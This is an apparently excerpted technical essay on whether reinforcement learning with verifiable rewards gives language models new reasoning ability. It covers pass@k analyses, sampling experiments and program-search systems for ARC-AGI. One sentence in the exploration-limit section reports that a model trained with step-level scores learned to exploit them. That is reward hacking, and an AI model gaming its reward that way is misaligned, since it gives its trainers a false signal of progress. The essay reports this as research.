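Most of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. To measure pass@16, you could draw 16 answers to each problem and see whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Researchers instead draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. Then they calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

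pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, c of which are right, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If 2 of 256 answers are right, a random sample of 16 includes at least one of them 12.1% of the time. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true value. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 11.8% here and is too low on average.

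A model can be much better at pass@1 and worse at pass@256. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 2% of the time, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Tries | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Starting at 46 tries per problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained model. Training has made the model 30 times as accurate on a single try, but has also made it unable to solve 40% of the problems.

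### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found crossings like this in mathematics, coding and visual problems. It compared publicly available RLVR models with their starting models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and usually moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

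The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

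After step 150, single-try accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones, while pass@256 fell on both. But in a comparison of six reinforcement learning methods, three finished at or slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did so on MATH-500, an easier set. These differences are small, so it is safer to conclude that training failed to extend the range of problems the model can solve than that training always narrows it.

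The pattern is similar for individual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model also solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's reasoning. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens of a text:

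perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | question and earlier tokens))

The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as its own more typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning paths.

The test is too insensitive to support that conclusion, and it covered only two problems. Perplexity is an average, so a few surprising tokens hardly affect it. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million under the base model raises perplexity by about 1.4%. If that token is the idea that solves the problem, the chain's perplexity is still ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

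Pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new reasoning patterns it learned from R1.

### Ability or lucky guessing?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess that way, but lucky guesses could still account for much of a high pass@1024 on this contest.

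Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought to check whether the models were guessing. They took the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries and looked for at least one correct chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found one for 24 of 25 such problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. On the AIME, they found one for 5 of 6 with the base model, after setting aside an unclear case, and 4 of 6 with the trained model. The curves still crossed after they removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right with no reasoning. Coding problems are the best evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

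One of the chains printed by Yue and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell correct reasoning from luck. They chose it from 2,048 samples as an example of correct reasoning. The problem describes a town of 900 residents, all of whom own candy hearts, while 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly two of these items belong to 437 residents and exactly three to 234, and the question is how many residents own all four. The base model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and tries again. It eventually sets up the right equation and answers 73, which is correct. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so although the method is right, the answer depended partly on luck.

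At a large enough k, pass@k does not measure ability, because any model that gives every token some probability will eventually write every possible answer. So whether a base model can solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets.

### How much can better sampling recover?

If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same without any training. In 2025 Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

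Sharpening whole answers is different from sharpening one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. Step A leads to six continuations, each with a total probability of 10%, and step B leads to only one, with a probability of 40%. Sharpening the first step alone makes the model choose A 84% of the time. Sharpening complete answers makes it choose B 98% of the time, because this method favors first steps that concentrate probability on one answer. Computing it exactly would require listing every possible answer, so the software approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and keeping or rejecting each change.

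Karan and Du reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the method on three pairs of base and trained models and got only 18% to 27% of reinforcement learning's improvement on the same benchmark. On AIME problems, the method did no better than always taking the most probable token. The sampler also produced more answers that repeated themselves or didn't finish within the 8,192-token limit, so a longer limit might have helped.

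Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement in the text the model wrote. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR, which raised its single-try accuracy from 10% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The trained model almost always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and it wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

In the main experiment, both models read the same text as it grew. Where their most probable next tokens agreed, the software sampled from the base model. Where they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, it used the trained model's choice. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Other variants tested which part of the intervention mattered:

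| How the answer was written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

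A single opening word recovered about a third of the improvement, which fits Kambhampati's view of added text as a cue. Most of the rest came from the trained model's token choices at later positions. Using the base model's most likely token at those positions helped much less. Inserting "Wait" by rule made results worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

These results partly support *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025), which found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use skills that the base model already has. A word such as "Wait" does seem to help only in the right places. But Zhang and colleagues also examined successful hybrid answers to 19 problems that the base model had missed in all 16 tries. About 75% of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and opening words, pauses and the prefix "Re-" made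 up less than 3%. The timing of reflection can't fully explain these successes unless a small minority of the borrowed tokens were responsible for nearly all of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues refer to "a few decisions" in their subtitle, but 4% of a long answer is around 250 tokens, and they haven't shown which of those tokens matter. Many probably just change the wording. An early choice can also redirect everything that follows, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model's uncertainty was a very good guide to where the trained model would differ from it, but the base model lacked the right choice at those points.

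At 256 tries the base and trained models were about equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid reached 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. The hybrid may have beaten the trained model partly because its answers were more varied. The trained model had apparently learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256, because its answers were too similar.

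Some researchers have also concluded from changes in the weights that reinforcement learning adds little that is new. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) treated the change to each layer as a table of numbers and kept only its strongest pattern, which can be written as one column multiplied by one row. They discarded the rest every ten training steps. Accuracy on new Countdown problems hardly fell, although rewards during training were lower. Ye and colleagues infer from this that RLVR improves sampling. But a simple change to the weights can have complicated effects, just as altering one line can change what a whole program does, so we can't tell from the simplicity of the change whether the resulting behaviour is new.

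### The exploration limit

RLVR learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, and the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one right answer falls quickly as the problem gets harder:

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group of 16 contains a right one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

Reinforcement learning could in theory find any solution that the model gives a nonzero probability, but a one-in-a-million solution would almost never earn a reward. Even 100 rounds on the same question would give the model only a 0.16% chance of finding it at least once.

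Yue and colleagues point out a major difference from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch: a language model starts reinforcement learning from a pretrained base model. There are so many possible texts that the model needs the base model's tendencies to get any reward at all, and those tendencies then keep it close to what the base model already does.

But the probability of a solution can change during training. Suppose a solution needs six steps and the model has a 1/10 chance of getting each one right, so the whole solution has a probability of one in a million. If training on easier problems that use the same steps raises each chance to 1/2, the solution's probability becomes 1 in 64, and about 22% of groups will contain it. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, relies on this effect.

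Partial rewards offer another way around the limit. Suppose a coding problem has ten tests, and four attempts pass 0, 2, 2 and 4 of them. If only a perfect program earns a reward, all four advantages are zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training pushes the model toward the attempt that passed four tests. This helps only if partly correct programs are steps toward correct ones. A program that always answers "no" may pass half the tests without being a step toward a correct program. DeepSeek had a similar problem when it scored individual reasoning steps and the model learned to exploit the scores.

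Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with worked solutions from a stronger model. At the start of each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to see how many tries the model needed. They then picked ten problems that it solved only after many tries and ten that it had just failed to solve. The stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the original model trained on them briefly before returning to reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

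With the curriculum, average pass@256 on the AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The curriculum enabled the models to solve 226 of the 538 problems they had initially failed (counting each model separately), but they could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before.

The result shows that the boundary can move, but not that reinforcement learning alone moved it, since a stronger model supplied the first solutions. The starting scores are also strangely low. Cai and colleagues report 0% on a single try at the 2024 AIME for Qwen3-8B, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20% for the base version of that model. The model may therefore have failed some of the "unsolved" problems because its answers were cut short or badly formatted, which training can fix without teaching it any mathematics.

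### New combinations of known functions

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows exactly what a base model learned from its training text, so several teams have designed small artificial tasks for which they know what the model has practised. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters and another doubles every letter, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then into "hheelloo".

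Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. The team then split the functions into two sets, used reinforcement learning to train the model on combinations from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other. The questions gave only the functions' names, so the model had to use what it had learned about what each one did.

Training on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90% but left it near zero on combinations of three or more. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although the model had never trained on anything longer. Before training on pairs, most of its errors came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading the order. Afterwards it no longer ignored functions, and most of its errors were mistakes within a single function.

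The pass@k curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On single functions and pairs, the gap between the models shrank with more tries. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one try to about 25 points at roughly 1,000. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because they trained and tested models on problems the base model could already solve, so the models could earn rewards without learning much that was new.

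The skill also carried over to arithmetic, but only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown. Without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, the model trained on string combinations solved 35% of three-number problems, compared with 17% for a model without that training.

Other experiments suggest that learning skills separately isn't enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practicing the skills separately did not reliably help with combinations. Yuan and colleagues agree that the training has to include combinations.

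But including them doesn't help if the model never gets one right. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the model had first seen worked two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. A warm-up with worked combinations raised accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%.

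The exploration limit can explain most of this disagreement. Yuan's model already solved some pairs before it trained on them, so training had successes to reinforce, and learning pairs then helped the model learn longer combinations. A model that starts with chains of four and never completes one has no successes to reinforce. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues more generally that whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new depends on whether the base model can carry out the individual steps and whether it ever samples a complete solution.

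Combining also works with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46% to 74%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models working on Countdown learned to produce expressions with structures they had not seen in training, but that this generalization had limits. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before lopsided ones, and continued to struggle when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)).

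### Building shortcuts

Llama's training text was full of nested functions, so Yuan's experiment may have strengthened something Llama had already learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe make this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), and avoid it by training a small transformer from scratch, which learned only to rewrite strings one rule at a time. If one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a".

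Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a particular letter. The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems step by step, so it had to find shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one move. Its earlier training had included no such moves, and a program could check whether each shortcut followed from the rules.

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 tries. It found valid shortcuts, reused them on other problems, and came to rely on them more than on single steps.

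The model also tried invalid shortcuts, and the use of advantages in training helped remove them. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, which gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A valid shortcut that appears in three right answers and two wrong ones gets a total push of about +4.0. An invalid one that appears in two right answers and nine wrong ones gets about −1.7. A simpler method, which trains the model only on its own correct answers, would reinforce both shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested that method too. The model improved faster at first, then stalled, and it used many more invalid shortcuts.

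They found the same effect when Qwen3-4B, a general language model, simplified logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the harder circuits in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. The team also checked 9 circuits for a simplification that training had never shown the model or required. The model used it in 7 of them, so it had learned something more general than a list of rewarded moves.

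These problems were hard only because of the limit on length. With a higher limit, the small model might have reached the same answers one rule at a time. The new skill it learned was doing in one step what had taken several. Chollet wanted a program-synthesis system to do this by adding useful combinations to its library as new pieces.

The model later learned to compress reductions into shortcuts if its earlier training had shown them one after another, but mostly didn't if that training had shown them about as often, scattered among other moves. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds and overtook single steps at around 12,500. Yue and colleagues followed a much larger model for only 450 training steps, and they left open whether more training could take a model past its base. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that it can. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues,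 *ProRL* presents evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model misses even with extensive sampling.

All the models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders can't check whether the models that now prove open conjectures can solve problems their base models wouldn't solve in a thousand tries.

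### Selection is what a search does

If Yue and colleagues are right that, in ordinary RLVR, every solution was already in the base model's repertoire, that would count against the idea that reinforcement learning invents new reasoning, but not against program search. A program synthesizer also finds only programs that its language can already express. "Flip left to right, paint red" was one of 25 possible two-step programs before the search began, and the search consisted of picking it out.

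The rarer a solution is, the more work it takes to select it. If a solution depends on 20 choices and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will write the whole solution about once in a million tries. Finding the right 20 together is therefore a large search, even though a critic could fairly say that the base model could already make each choice.

Pass@k also gives the base model a perfect evaluator, which it doesn't have in use. On the 2024 AIME, Zhang and colleagues' base model had at least one right answer among 16 for 37% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only 17%. With the trained model, the most common answer was right for 27%. A user without an answer key therefore gains a good deal from training, even if the two models have the same pass@k score at 256 tries.

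The difficulty for Chollet's claim is the timing of the search. RLVR is a program search in a fairly strict sense, but the search happens during training, on problems with known answers. Yuan's combinations and Abdulsalam's circuits show that what the model finds in training can work on new problems, which the model may then solve without searching.

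## What changes when the programs are code that can be run?

When a candidate program is code, a computer can run it on the task's examples and discard it if the results are wrong. Chollet's first reservation about o3 was that a rule in English doesn't allow this, because a language model has to carry out the rule and judge the result. Developers have since built systems that write rules in Python and others that write them in English for the same puzzles, and reasoning models now often write and run code during a task. So far, checking predictions against known results seems to matter more than which language the rule is in.

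### One wrong rule, tested both ways

In the flip-and-paint puzzle, "turn a quarter clockwise, paint red" is a wrong rule that happens to fit the first example. In Python it looks like this:

```
def transform(grid):
    turned = [list(row) for row in zip(*grid[::-1])]
    return [[2 if cell == 1 else cell for cell in row] for row in turned]
```

The second line turns the grid and the third changes every 1 to a 2. Running the program on both examples gives:

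```
             Input      Correct output   Program's output
Example 1    1 1 0      0 2 2            0 2 2
             1 0 0      0 0 2            0 0 2
             0 0 0      0 0 0            0 0 0

Example 2    1 0 0      0 0 2            2 2 2
             1 0 0      0 0 2            2 0 0
             1 1 0      0 2 2            0 0 0
```

The program gets six of the nine cells in the second example wrong, which rules it out. Running it again would get the same six cells wrong.

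To test the English version, a model has to write out the turned grid itself, and it may reject a correct rule because it made a mistake while applying it. A model that gets one cell in 1,000 wrong will apply a correct rule to three of the largest grids without a mistake only 7% of the time. The model may also accept a wrong rule, because it can see the correct output and can easily write down the grid it expects instead of the one the rule produces.

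### Inferring the rule or predicting the grid

Running a program tests only whether it fits the examples. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that about 9% of the programs that fit all of an ARC task's examples still gave the wrong answer on the test grid. A majority vote among the programs that fit would have corrected roughly half of these errors.

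Their main question was whether a network should write a program at all. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same artificial puzzles in two ways. One kind of model wrote Python programs, which researchers call induction. The other kind, which used transduction, predicted the output grid directly and never stated a rule. The inductive model wrote 2,048 programs per task, and software kept those that fit the examples. A combined system used the programs first and turned to direct prediction only if none of them fit. The table gives the share of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks that each solved in two tries, depending on which model had written the descriptions for the training puzzles:

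| Descriptions written by | Writing programs | Predicting the grid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

Programs outperformed direct prediction only with the better training data. The combined scores are high because the two methods mostly solved different tasks. To rule out chance, the team trained many models from different random starting points, and each method kept solving much the same tasks. Programs did better on exact calculations and on rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction did better on visual concepts that are easy to recognize but hard to define in code.

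Larger systems showed the same split. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on that year's contest, the best single-method entries scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from combining the two methods.

A reasoning model without tools falls between these methods. It can state a rule, as an inductive model does, but it has no more outside confirmation than a model that predicts the grid directly.

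### From 8,000 Python programs to 40 English instructions

In June 2024, before reasoning models existed, Ryan Greenblatt ran a large search of the inductive kind, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle and ran them all on the puzzle's examples. He then showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising programs and collected about 3,000 attempts to repair them. He chose which answers to submit by majority vote among the programs that fit the examples.

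The system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public tasks with the repairs and 37% without them. Since each doubling of the number of programs added only about 3 percentage points, Greenblatt estimated that his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without repairs, about 12 times as many as he used. Seeing the real output probably accounted for much of the gain, because GPT-4o often misread grids and made off-by-one errors. But a second look at the code might have helped by itself, and Greenblatt didn't test the two effects separately.

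In its post on o1, ARC Prize concluded from results like this one that, in general, accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of the computing budget as long as an outside check can identify the right answer.

Greenblatt also used the result to dispute Chollet's claim that language models don't synthesize new programs for the task they are given. He argued that searching through 6,000 random Python programs would never solve an ARC puzzle, so GPT-4o's guesses must already have been close to the right program. He regards that as a weak form of learning from the examples. But GPT-4o couldn't identify the right program among its guesses, so the programs had to be run to find it. The experiment therefore supports the design Chollet had recommended, in which a neural network guides a search through code, but it is evidence against his low opinion of what the network contributes.

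In December 2024 the developer Jeremy Berman used Greenblatt's approach with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got better results from fewer programs by evolving them. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the method. The model wrote Python functions, software ranked them by how well they did on the examples, and the best ones became the starting point for new versions. ARC Prize measured a score of 53.6% on hidden tasks, compared with 14% for the same model alone.

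Berman then gave up Python because he found that the rules in ARC-AGI-2, which often depend on context, turned into long, fragile code. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his 2025 system, which kept the evolutionary search but used plain English instructions written by the reasoning model Grok-4. The system starts with 30 instructions per task. If none is perfect, Grok-4 revises the best five separately, and if that fails too, it writes five more that combine ideas from the best so far. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

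The system scores an instruction by having other copies of Grok-4 apply it to the example inputs, then comparing the grids they produce with the correct ones. So an English program can be tested against the task. Chollet's objection applies to the step where a model carries out the instruction, but not to the comparison. Partial credit gives nearly full marks to a correct rule applied with one mistake, but also to a wrong rule that fails in a single cell.

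Berman said in an interview with Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, that the switch to English descriptions worked because models had become strong enough to verify them. The improvement on ARC-AGI-1 can't be credited to English alone, since he also moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the much stronger Grok-4. Eric Pang's system from the same month, which evolved a growing library of Python programs, is a closer comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 26.0% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $476, against 29.4% for $3,648 with Berman's. On 120 tasks, Berman's English system solved about four more than Pang's, at nearly eight times the price.

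### Learning from failed programs

In all these systems the model stays the same, so more sampling brings smaller and smaller gains. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) presents SOAR, which also trains the model. For each puzzle, an open-weight model writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair them, concentrating on the promising ones while still trying others. SOAR then chooses the answer by a vote that weights each program in proportion to the number of examples it gets right.

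SOAR can also learn from programs that fail. The quarter-turn program is wrong for the flip-and-paint puzzle, but it correctly solves a different puzzle that has the same inputs and takes the program's outputs as its answers. The researchers add that puzzle and its solution to the training data. This depends on running the code, because a model that applied an English rule itself could make a mistake, and the new training example would then pair the rule with the wrong output.

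The models solved 1% to 2% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks in a single attempt and 14% to 26% with search. Four rounds of training on their own attempts added 10 to 19 percentage points, and training on the test puzzles without their answers added 3 to 5 more. The best result was 52%. Kambhampati's phrase about compiling reasoning into retrieval fits SOAR well, except that the reasoning SOAR compiles is an explicit program search.

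Chollet and colleagues call systems like these refinement loops: a feedback signal guides repeated changes to a program, each meant to make it slightly better. Their category includes methods that train a neural network on the examples of one puzzle, treating its weights as the program. One of these, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, yet solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It keeps adjusting one set of numbers and never compares rival candidates, so a refinement loop isn't always a search in the sense of generating candidates and rejecting the bad ones.

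The report also gives an example of what an outside loop adds to a model that already reasons. Software from Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues expect AI companies to build such loops into their own products. They add that such a loop works only if the model already knows enough about the subject and there is a source of feedback.

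### A search with no neural network

AlexNot has an exact interpreter and an exact evaluator but no language model. Case and Danger built it to see how far symbolic search could get without deep learning (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). AlexNot evolves programs, favouring those that describe a puzzle's examples most compactly. Instead of a learned prior, it uses hand-written pattern-matchers based on the core knowledge that ARC assumes.

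AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, or 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, whereas Berman's English system cost about $30 per task. The 2020 winner scored only 1.6%, so a better-guided search can score much higher than brute force without a neural network.

AlexNot still missed 104 tasks, although it could run and check every program perfectly. Reliable execution can't make up for a prior that rarely suggests the right program. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, though the two scores may come from different hidden tasks. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and the combined score is a good argument for their position.

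### Writing a game's rules as a program

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. At each step, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Moves tried in a simulation don't count as actions, so an accurate program of the game's rules is very useful.

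*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness released in July 2026. Schema gives the model two tasks, deciding what the objects in the grid are and discovering how each action changes them. The model writes its answer as a program, tests the program against the moves recorded so far, and uses it to plan before making more moves.

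Suppose a blue square has moved one cell to the right on each of 20 key presses, and the model has written a program with that rule. On the 21st press, the square has a grey cell to its right and doesn't move. When the model runs the program on the recorded key presses, it predicts the wrong position at step 21. The model adds a rule that grey cells block movement, then reruns all 21 steps to check that the program predicts every position correctly.

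On the public games, Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without Schema, Sol scored 13.33% on the same set. If a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which favoured high scores. ARC Prize also made the 25 public games easier than the hidden ones, and the public games may have been in newer models' training data.

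Was it the program that made the difference? Sergey Rodionov had built a similar agent, described in Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, but it combined several techniques, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. For a follow-up, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions. The first had to keep a description of the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain the rules as a program. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check it by replay, reproducing every recorded frame exactly. These are their average scores on the public games:

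| Model and reasoning effort | Words | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the model to maintain a program did not reliably improve scores, and it lowered GPT-5.5's. The version with replay checks always scored highest, though it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the version with words. Using a better model or more reasoning effort often affected scores more than the choice of version did.

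This is the most direct evidence on Chollet's first reservation, but it has limits. The replay version also came with ready-made templates and tools, so its lead may not be due to checking alone. Each agent played each game only once. Every agent could run Python, and even the one that kept its rules in words could write short scripts for calculations, so the comparison is between agents that had to maintain a program and agents that could use code as they pleased.

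Other results favour leaving the choice to the model. Strands Agents, a company's agent software, uses a method that keeps the game's history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind it, the method matched the scores of harnesses such as Schema with about a fifth of the tokens. Tufa Labs, whose entry in the 2026 contest runs a model with 27 billion parameters, told ARC Prize that hand-made tools hurt the model and that letting it improvise worked better.

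An exact check doesn't stop an agent from pursuing a bad idea, either. In one of Rodionov's discarded runs, the agent with replay checks used 1,008 actions on a level that took people 61. Replay only tests a program against what has already happened, so a false theory of a game can fit every move so far, just as the quarter-turn program fits a puzzle with one example.

### Checking without outside feedback

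A model that can't run its rule has to find its own mistakes, and when right rules are rare, most of the rules that pass a moderately good check can still be wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate rules is right, and the model accepts 90% of the right rules and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 9 right rules and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted rule has only an 8% chance of being right. A second check raises this to 45% if its errors are independent of the first check's, but it doesn't help if the model misreads the grid in the same way both times.

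Berman's experience suggests that such repeated errors are common. He has more than 100,000 records of reasoning models writing obviously false instructions. A model might reason for 20 minutes, describe a plainly asymmetrical object as symmetrical, and still fail to recognize the error after being corrected. He doesn't say how often this happens.

Models sometimes flag possible errors in their own solutions. Chollet and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.5 writing that its solution "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" and going back to look for alternatives. A few quotations can't show how often these doubts are justified, or how many errors go unflagged.

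Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 reasoning models they tested weren't misled by their own earlier mistakes, but not being misled by a mistake is easier than finding it. The models that Panda and colleagues tested almost never recovered from a wrong first answer.

Rodionov's results are tentative evidence that more reasoning can replace some outside checking. With GPT-5.5, the replay version's lead over the version with words shrank from 6.8 points to 2.3 when the model had more room to reason. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead shrank from 6.6 to 2.8, partly because both versions were close to the maximum score. With the older GPT-5.4, however, the lead grew from 5 to 13. Rodionov suggests that agents without a supplied checker may write their own checks when they are unsure, but he did not test this. If he is right, the stronger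 models are better at deciding when to use a computer to check their work, but they may still need one.

### Do models that run code meet Chollet's standard?

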